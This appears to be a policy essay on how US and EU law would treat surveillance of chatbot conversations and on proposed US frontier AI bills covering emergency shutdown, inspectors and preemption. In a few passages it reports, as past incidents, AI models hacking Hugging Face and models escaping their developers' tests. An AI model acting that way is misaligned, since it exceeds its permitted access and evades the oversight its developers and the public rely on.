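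The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. Six justices disagreed, and Justice Kagan, writing for five of them, said that protection doesn't depend on how much officials find. She also reasoned that nearly everything on a smartphone requires the user to opt in, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and it preserved the rule that police can search without a warrant in an emergency.

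Kagan also compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chat log fits that description well. But *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, by the lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), warns against relying on *Chatrie* alone, because that case is about location. It suggests combining *Chatrie* with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit required a warrant for the contents of emails that a provider stores. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on that point.

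The government's best reply is that a chatbot company does more than store the message. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* suggests that courts should now ask whether a company is the intended recipient of information or merely its steward. An email provider is a steward, but a person who types a question into Claude wants Anthropic's computers to process it and answer, much as a person wants Google to process a search. The lawyer Fallon points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a 2025 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

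*Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, though, and is hard to reconcile with Kagan's reasoning about ordinary phone use. A patient's questions about a rash can also reveal more than a list of the places the patient went. A court would therefore probably require a warrant for the questions. The protection could be weaker when several companies handle them, as with the clinic's app. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports lawyers' concern that a court might find users have less expectation of privacy when a service passes their data to outside plug-ins or layers of AI agents.

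### Rulings on AI conversations so far

As of May 2026, federal courts had apparently not decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The best-known rulings on AI conversations deal with related issues.

In February, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged communications with a lawyer. According to Mondaq's *The Claude Transcript Problem*, Rakoff also found no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because Claude's privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties and the authorities. This isn't a Fourth Amendment ruling, and that amendment also protects papers never shared with a lawyer, but prosecutors may still use the reasoning in Fourth Amendment cases.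 Saiber's *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026) objects that the reasoning would apply equally to Gmail, Outlook and Slack, which have similar policies.

In June, another Manhattan judge refused to quash a warrant for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records in *United States v. Kim*. Because the government had a warrant, the judge didn't need to decide whether it could have obtained the records without one.

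Private litigants can also obtain users' chats, and the Fourth Amendment does little to stop them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million anonymised conversations for a copyright case. A New York state judge protected one user's records from a business rival, but because they were legal research for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

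The most worrying demands for user data start with a prompt instead of a suspect. In 2025, federal agents investigating child exploitation knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, so the agents got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the one person who had entered that prompt. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that if OpenAI can find one account this way, it can presumably list every account that entered a given prompt. Police could then ask for the identity of everyone who had asked about a particular poison, including novelists and worried parents.

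Geofence warrants show how fast such a method can spread without new legislation. Google received its first in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It has since moved Location History onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer these warrants. An AI company could similarly protect its users by storing less data, but it would then have fewer records for investigating abuse.

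### What the Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose

The Fourth Amendment doesn't stop a company from voluntarily giving its customers' chats to the police, but the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally does, if it covers chatbots. The act still lets providers disclose messages in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, with a user's consent, to protect their own rights or property, or in reports of child sexual abuse material. When the government compels disclosure, the act requires a warrant for most message contents but only a subpoena for basic details such as a customer's name and address.

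Congress wrote the act for services that carry messages and services that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn argues that chatbots qualify because courts have for over 20 years treated data passing between a person and a website as electronic communications, even though a machine is at the other end. In the Sherlock Holmes case, the agent cited the act in the application, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may just have reused a template. The lawyers in Perkins Coie's account broadly agree that the act covers many chatbots, but they accept that a judge could decide otherwise because its definitions are dated.

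If a court ruled that the act doesn't apply, the main effect would be on voluntary disclosure. The constitutional argument for requiring a warrant would remain, but an American AI company could choose to give the police any conversation, limited mainly by its own promises and state law. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives user content to the police, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas.

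Even if the act does apply, company policies may allow disclosures that its emergency exception doesn't cover. In September 2026, Anthropic's reviewers reported a Florida woman who had allegedly written to Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the police arrested her. That threat could plausibly fit the exception. But Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. To disclose a threat to property alone, Anthropic would need another legal ground, such as the user's consent to the policy.

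### When a company's scanning becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment restrains private companies only when they act as the government's agents. Most of the cases involve companies such as Google that scan for child sexual abuse images. They scan voluntarily, but the D.C. Circuit (2026) notes that they must report any images they find.

Defendants argue that this duty makes the company a government agent, but courts have mostly disagreed. The Tenth Circuit (2025) held that Microsoft and the chat service Chatstep were not government agents when they scanned a user's images. The Second Circuit reached the same result for the messaging app Kik, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken by ECSPs to Rout Out*. Companies have their own reasons to keep such images off their services, and they are not required to search for them.

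A separate search may occur when an official opens the file. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), which FindLaw summarises, a private company received boxes of films and gave them to the FBI. An agent watched the films, which nobody at the company had done, and the Supreme Court held that he needed a warrant to do so. Appeals courts disagree about how this ruling applies when software has matched an image to a known one but no employee has looked at it. PPSA (2026), a privacy group, urged the Supreme Court in June to consider that question and whether a legal duty to report makes a difference.

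Under the *Walter* rule, if software flags a chatbot conversation and sends it to the police unread, officers may need a warrant to read it, except in an emergency. If an employee reads it first, officers can probably read as much as the employee did. Companies that want their reports to hold up in court therefore have a reason to let staff read more private conversations.

*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed them to test in some other cases. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because officials had encouraged them and wanted the results. A law that required AI companies to scan conversations, rather than only report what they found, would clearly make the scanning a government search. Heavy official pressure might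 too, even if a company described its scanning as voluntary.

### Hotel registers and bank reports

Regulators could also ask for records a company already keeps, such as identity checks or lists of banned users. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, because a hotelier who refused could be jailed before a neutral decision-maker had reviewed the demand. A law giving officials instant access to an AI company's customer files would have the same defect, but a subpoena that the company could contest beforehand would probably be acceptable.

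*Patel* protects the hotel, however, and guests benefit only if the hotel objects. The Court also applies looser rules to inspections of "closely regulated" industries. It has recognised only four, including firearms dealing and mining, and the *Patel* majority was reluctant to add more. Still, each new statute on frontier AI would make it a little easier to argue that AI development is closely regulated too.

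*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is the government's best precedent for compulsory reports. It upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's requirement that banks report large cash transactions, partly because the bank is itself a party to the transaction. A chatbot company is arguably a party to the conversation in the same way. But a conversation can reveal far more than a report of a $12,000 deposit, including a person's illnesses, politics and worst moods. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise serious constitutional difficulties, and requiring reports on chatbot conversations would be a very large extension.

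### The European test

Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications. Article 8 protects personal data, which others may use only fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another basis in law. A law may limit these rights if it meets several conditions:

- It states the limits clearly.
- It leaves the essence of the right intact.
- It genuinely serves a recognised public aim.
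- It goes no further than that aim requires, and its benefits justify the intrusion.

Surveillance laws usually fail the last condition, the proportionality test. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages, though not their contents, for at least six months. The law covered people without even an indirect link to crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court allowed general retention of such records only during a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review. It did not allow general retention for fighting ordinary crime, however serious. The Court also objected to general retention by companies that host content. It has since been more lenient about IP addresses, which reveal less.

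Access to the content of communications is even harder to justify. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about American surveillance, the Court held that a law giving authorities generalised access to this content violates the essence of Article 7, so no public benefit can justify it.

European law also covers companies' voluntary scanning, which the Fourth Amendment does not restrict. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground to process personal data and a stronger one for health data, such as a patient's description of a rash. An AI company may well have a legitimate interest in detecting threats, but it must limit its scanning to what that purpose requires.

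### Whether the ban on general monitoring covers chatbots

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids governments from giving "intermediary services" a general duty to monitor the information they carry or store, or to actively look for illegal activity. These services include hosts, which store user-provided information at the users' request.

A chatbot fits this definition only in part. The user provides the prompts and uploaded files, which the company stores so the user can return to the conversation, but the model generates the answers. A company could reasonably claim the ban's protection for saved prompts. A government could reply that storage is a minor part of a service that mainly produces text. The Court used similar reasoning in 2017 when it classified Uber as a transport service, even though its app connects drivers and passengers. The Court doesn't appear to have settled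 how the ban applies to chatbots, so their providers can't count on it. The provider of a chatbot built into a social network or search engine has a stronger claim, at least for the parts of the service that store or find other people's content.

Article 18 of the same act also requires a host to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A chatbot provider that is protected, as a host, from a duty to scan could therefore still have to report evidence of such crimes that it happened to find. US federal law doesn't generally impose a duty to report threats of violence.

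The Court's rulings on filtering show what counts as "general" monitoring. In *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012), a music-rights group wanted a social network to filter everything its users stored, permanently and at its own expense. The Court refused, partly because the filter might block lawful material. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), it let a national court order the removal of posts that repeated a specific insult already found unlawful, as long as Facebook didn't have to assess each post for itself. Software can search for a known insult or image, but detecting planned violence requires interpreting every sentence because there is no reference copy to match.

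### One scanning law under both systems

Suppose a law requires every chatbot provider to scan every conversation for planned violence and report suspects to the police.

In the United States, the scanning would be a government search under *Skinner* if courts extend *Chatrie* to chats. The government would have no warrant and no suspicion of any particular user. It would cite the "special needs" exception, under which *Skinner* upheld the railway tests because their purpose was safety. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), however, the Supreme Court refused to apply the exception to a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The hospital's ultimate goal was to get the women into treatment, but the Court ruled against it because the immediate purpose was to produce evidence for the police. Compulsory reporting to the police has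 much the same purpose, so the law would probably fail under *Ferguson*.

In Europe, the ban on general monitoring would block a national version of the law if chatbots count as hosts. The EU's own legislature could write an exception to the ban, but not to the Charter. Even with that exception, the law would probably fail the Charter's proportionality test because it would cover everyone, permanently, without any link to a crime. False alarms would also count against it. When the Court reviewed the screening of airline passengers in 2022, it noted that at least five out of six automated matches had proved wrong, and it required human review. About 999 in 1,000 flags from the hypothetical violence detector described earlier would be wrong. A court might also find that the law violates the essence of Article 7, though the government could answer that officials would see only the flagged conversations.

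Changing the law's purpose or scope would change its chances. The outcomes below are predictions.

| Version of the law | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Scan everyone and report suspects to the police | Probably fails, because the search serves law enforcement | Probably fails, because it covers everyone |
| Scan everyone and show a helpline, with no report or stored record | Better chance, because the purpose is safety | Better chance under the Charter, but the monitoring ban may apply |
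| Scan everyone briefly during a serious terrorist threat | Uncertain; a court has upheld bag searches on the New York subway | Uncertain; the Court has allowed automated analysis of traffic and location data, but not of contents |
| Scan one suspect's account with a judge's approval | Lawful with a valid warrant or wiretap order | Lawful under a clear and proportionate law |

The helpline version resembles the crisis duty in Canada's Bill C-34. It is also the easiest to widen, because the scanning software would already be running and a legislature or regulator would only have to add a reporting requirement.

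An unlawful scanning law might remain in force for years. In Europe, the data retention law was eight years old when the Court of Justice struck it down. American users could show that a scanning law affected them, since it would cover every conversation, but winning might not help people the police had already arrested. Courts often admit evidence that officers gathered in good-faith reliance on a statute or warrant that later proves invalid. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found the geofence warrant unconstitutional but still let prosecutors use the data.

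## Where new laws should draw the line: the bills and the dispute over reach

The Constitution rules out some kinds of AI oversight, but Congress still has wide latitude to decide which companies to regulate and how heavily. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward four proposals that would let officials stop a dangerous frontier model. All four place their main duties on developers and differ mostly over who should inspect the models and what officials must show before intervening.

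### Four bills

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D); Trahan alone leads the revision | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D) and Maloy (R) | Lieu (D) and Moran (R) |
| Main duty on developers | Publish safety plans and reports; the largest also hire licensed private inspectors | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Meet federal safety standards and admit government evaluators | Keep a working way to suspend or shut down advanced systems |
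| Power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary, over an imminent catastrophic risk | Refusal of approval | Commerce Secretary, if a release seems unacceptably dangerous | Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced | Discussion draft | Introduced in July |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a classic licence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. The bill's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, doesn't trust companies to keep voluntary promises. He argued in October that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind competitors that don't, which creates a collective action problem for the whole industry (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

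The SAFE draft gives officials the most control over how companies build models. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

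The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Developers would have to maintain methods for suspending their systems, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Such an order would bind only the developer, but the clinic's app and everything else that ran on the model would stop working. Customers were similarly affected when Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

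### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of requirements. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years is a "large" developer and must publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, one of perhaps five companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed private inspector.

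Requiring both high revenue and high AI spending fixes one weakness of the state laws. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model wouldn't become a large developer until it had spent a billion dollars on AI. A laboratory with rich investors and no product would still avoid the heavier duties because its revenue would be too low. But it would have to file the reports, and it could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. New York sets no fine for such developers.

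The bill also counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt, whereas California's law requires a death or injury. Under the bill's definition, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the hacking of Hugging Face.

Fine-tuning counts toward the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, as it does in California, and in both cases it is slightly unclear whose operations count. On the most natural reading, the bill does not cover a company that adds 10^22 operations to someone else's model. It regulates modification mainly through the original developer, who must publish a new report after a "substantial modification". Releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way qualifies if the change is significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

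A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds for computing and money by regulation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary couldn't lower them. That limit would prevent the kind of expansion Robin Hanson predicts, and officials could raise the thresholds to release developers from the rules as computing gets cheaper. But if someone worked out how to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring it under the act.

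Officials would have more freedom to add to the duties of companies already covered. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. Over time, the rules could therefore cover a smaller share of developers while requiring more of each.

### Emergency orders and the people they reach

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets the same minimum casualties and damage for a catastrophic incident as New York's law. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This limits the purposes for which the Secretary could use the power, which wouldn't include responding to an app that gave a patient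 bad advice about a rash or to a model whose opinions officials disliked.

The word "imminent" limits the power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of disaster. Under a literal reading, a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away. A judge would probably look for a stricter meaning, but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring that the harm itself be near.

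An order could also restrict categories of people, particular uses or particular ways of accessing the model. The Secretary could bar foreigners, or stop all work on viruses, while leaving the model available to everyone else. For a clinic with no foreign users and no virus work, this is much better than a shutdown. But an order aimed at foreigners would push the developer to check every user's nationality.

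Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would extend to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. If a company had already downloaded the model's weights and fine-tuned them for medical conversations, the order would apply to the company's model but arguably not to the company, because it wasn't acting together with any of those parties. The drafters evidently wanted orders to cover dangerous downstream models, but they may have missed the case where that matters most, since a developer can't switch off weights that other people hold.

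The bill would give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Secretary would have to state the reasons, notify Congress within three days and normally let the developer respond first. At a hearing, the government would have to justify its order and hand over all the information behind it. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

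A court could review the order only once it was final, except for claims that the act or the Secretary's powers under it are unconstitutional. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar episode could again end before a judge heard the developer's main arguments. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a much faster check. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

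| An order issued on the evening of June 12, 2026 | Commerce's actual letter | FRONTIER Act, July text | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal chance to respond beforehand | No | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent | No |
| First required check | None | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Government must go to court by June 15 |
| When it lapses if officials do nothing more | Never | July 27 at the latest | June 15 |

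Customers gain less from either proposal. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer gets a hearing. The Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a clinic might again have to learn from news reports why its app had stopped working.

The act would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action with that purpose or effect. This right to sue might cover an informal request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, although a developer that needs the government's goodwill would still have reason not to use it. Officials could also give a different reason for acting. Commerce cited foreign military intelligence in its letter to Anthropic, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

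### What happens to state laws

Congress can override state AI laws by statute, but a president can't do so by executive order. President Trump tried to weaken them with an order in December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order criticized Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name, so it was aimed at rules on uses as well as on frontier models. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

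The order also asked for a federal law to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety and states' own use of AI. In July 2025, the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to drop a similar measure, a moratorium on state AI laws, from a budget bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing".

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise in a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years but left rules on deployment alone. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that software industry groups supported the draft, while critics of its preemption clause included Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026)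 reports that Trahan's office expected the clause to override California's training-data law, AB 2013.

The FRONTIER Act took over the draft's safety provisions, and its July text has a narrower preemption clause with no expiration date. Under that clause, states could no longer impose new duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits connected with those risks, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. AB 2013 would probably survive, because it helps customers compare models and has little to do with catastrophic risks.

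Most state rules on uses would survive too. A state could still make the clinic test its app for missed melanomas, ban nudification tools, or regulate companion chatbots for minors. But the July clause reaches past frontier developers in two places, and its sponsors' summary doesn't draw attention to either:

- It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, including developers below 10^26 operations. A state couldn't require a small developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, although federal law wouldn't require one either. Each time the Under Secretary raised the threshold, more companies would fall into this gap.
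- It blocks state reporting duties for "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without saying that the incidents must be catastrophic. A state might be unable to make the company behind a medical model report that it had missed cancers. The clause's heading refers to "frontier AI", so a judge could read it more narrowly.

Preemption can creep as well, then. A federal law that regulates a handful of companies could stop states from regulating thousands.

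Trahan's revision would remove much of the problem. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the revision would override only less stringent state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR and SAFE wouldn't override stronger state laws either. ARI's blueprint would have a similar effect, because a company that complies with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule on the same conduct only if the federal rule protects people at least as well. It is easy to tell which of two reporting deadlines is stricter, but harder to compare audit requirements. Companies would probably litigate the hard cases, and would have to meet both rules in the meantime.

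### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if everyone voted.

A veto is a serious possibility. In September, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development, and Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". His administration does restrict models when it wants to, so a bill that wrote its current practice into law might interest him more than one that added new duties. But he would be giving up the freedom to act without publishing criteria or involving a judge.

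The four proposals will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. But by December he had not formally joined Trahan's revision, so SAFE is the only one of the three newest proposals with a Republican sponsor.

The elections have also changed the negotiations over state law. In September, three senators, two of them Republicans, were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Republicans will now have less power to insist on the override. Democrats also took full control of six more states, which may well legislate before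 Congress does. Companies that want a single national rule therefore have more reason to accept a strict one.

### A few developers, or the uses of their models

ARI would limit federal frontier oversight to developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its best argument is that the most serious risks are concentrated in a few companies that can afford to deal with them. Fine-tuners, clinics and patients would have no new federal duties. The regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

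The strongest reply is that dangerous abilities won't stay with those companies. A modifier can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and Goemans and colleagues showed that tools and extra computing power at the time of use can greatly improve a small model. ARI partly concedes the point. It calls compute an imperfect proxy, would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed schedule, and expects the number of developers and "instances of significant fine-tuning" to grow. Under its proposal, the regulator could add categories of risk but never remove one, so the regulator's discretion leans toward more oversight. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets its thresholds change only in ways that reduce oversight.

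ARI's original risk categories already extend beyond weapons and hacking to "harmful manipulation", which includes large-scale influence operations. Foreign propaganda is a reasonable concern, but a federal standard for what counts as manipulation would bring officials much closer to judging the content of models' output, and courts would probably review it more strictly than a standard for securing model weights.

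Another school would leave models alone and regulate uses under laws that already exist. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot, and the Federal Trade Commission needed no AI statute to act against Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition. Under this approach, regulators can look at actual results and don't have to define a frontier model. It also gives officials the least control over who may build or rent computing power, so it appeals to people who fear that control more than they fear the models.

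Regulating uses through existing law has trouble with harms that nobody can undo, because most existing law works by punishing people or making them pay afterwards, and no company could compensate for a pandemic. A rule about uses that covered only deployers would also have missed the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, because no clinic, bank or other deployer was using them. Liability of the kind in the SAFE draft might answer part of this objection by making developers pay for what their models do to outsiders, without requiring an official to approve each model first.

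### Private inspectors or officials

People who accept frontier oversight still disagree about who should carry it out. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favors the FRONTIER Act's licensed private inspectors. It argues that they have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department, and that competition would give them good incentives. Commerce would set the licensing criteria and intervene only if a catastrophic risk were imminent. Dean Ball, who calls the present arrangement informal licensing, also prefers private verification to a government license. An official who doesn't decide on ordinary releases has less opportunity to trade approval for favors.

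The weak point is that developers pay the inspectors. There are only about five very large developers, so each makes up roughly a fifth of the market, and an inspector that annoys one has few other potential clients. The July text does require inspectors to be independent, and the Under Secretary could revoke an inspector's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. But the text would also protect inspectors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so they would not be liable for carelessness alone.

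ARI thinks no healthy market for such inspectors exists yet, so it would start with government examiners. Private inspectors could come in later, in stages. Developers would pay them through a fund that the regulator runs, and the government would eventually assign one of the two inspectors for each type of risk. These are good answers to the question of who pays, but they depend on the government competing with the companies it would examine to hire and keep people who understand frontier models.

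Private inspection also leaves officials with more power than its supporters suggest. An administration that can revoke an inspector's licence can pressure the inspector and, through the inspector, the developer. Publishing the reasons for each revocation would help limit this pressure.

### Rules along the whole chain

Some people want legal duties at every stage, from the cloud company to the deployer. Their best argument is that no single company understands the whole AI system, as Reed and colleagues found, so parts that each looked safe on their own can cause harm in combination. Requiring companies to tell others in the chain about known flaws could help without burdening them much.

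The objection is that a rule for everyone is expensive and tends to become surveillance. If each of the roughly 9,700 actors that Cen and colleagues identified had to assess the others, small firms would spend much of their time on forms, and after an accident every company could blame another. A more modest rule would make each company responsible only for what it controls. Under the EU's rule, for example, those who modify ordinary general-purpose models have to document only their own changes.

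A bill announced in September would move somewhat in this direction. According to WLRN, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for organizations on tracking AI agents, checking who built them and monitoring what they do. If these guidelines stayed voluntary, they would cost small businesses little. But buyers and insurers could start to demand compliance, as lawyers predict for the Illinois audits.

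Lawmakers could also give deployers the final say over whether and how to use a model. This works well for mistakes, because a doctor at the clinic knows the patients, answers for the treatment and can overrule a bad suggestion on the spot. But it is poor protection against misuse, since a fraud ring can be a deployer too and shouldn't have the final say over a model's safeguards. Even an honest clinic can't tell from a model's everyday answers whether the model would also help someone make a pathogen.

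### What the disagreement is about

Part of the dispute is about who can prevent a given harm most cheaply, which varies with the harm. Suppose 5,000 businesses use a model that will explain how to grow a dangerous virus if someone phrases the question cleverly. The developer can fix the model for $2 million, or each business can spend $10,000 on a filter. The developer should clearly fix it, because the filters would cost $50 million in total and a single careless business could still let the answer through.

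Suppose the clinic's app misses melanomas on dark skin. The clinic might test for this with its own records for $20,000. A developer that tested equally thoroughly for all 5,000 businesses would spend $100 million, mostly on uses it doesn't understand and with records it doesn't have. These figures are invented, but the pattern probably holds for many harms. Advocates of model rules and advocates of use rules may therefore often be thinking of different accidents.

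The two sides also disagree about how quickly dangerous capabilities will spread. If small, cheap models will soon be able to help with biological weapons, a regime limited to a few rich developers won't be enough for long. If such abilities stay expensive, rules along the whole chain would burden thousands of businesses for little benefit. Better evidence could change minds on both sides.

The disagreement over how far to trust government is harder to settle with evidence. Schiff and ARI worry that companies will put profit ahead of safety, so they want officials or closely supervised inspectors to check them. Supporters of private verification worry more about how officials would use a power to approve models. Both groups had good reason to worry in 2026, when models escaped from their developers' tests and the government cut off customers without explaining why. ARI's 72-hour rule should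 appeal to both, because officials could issue an order the same night but would have to go to court within three days to keep it in force.
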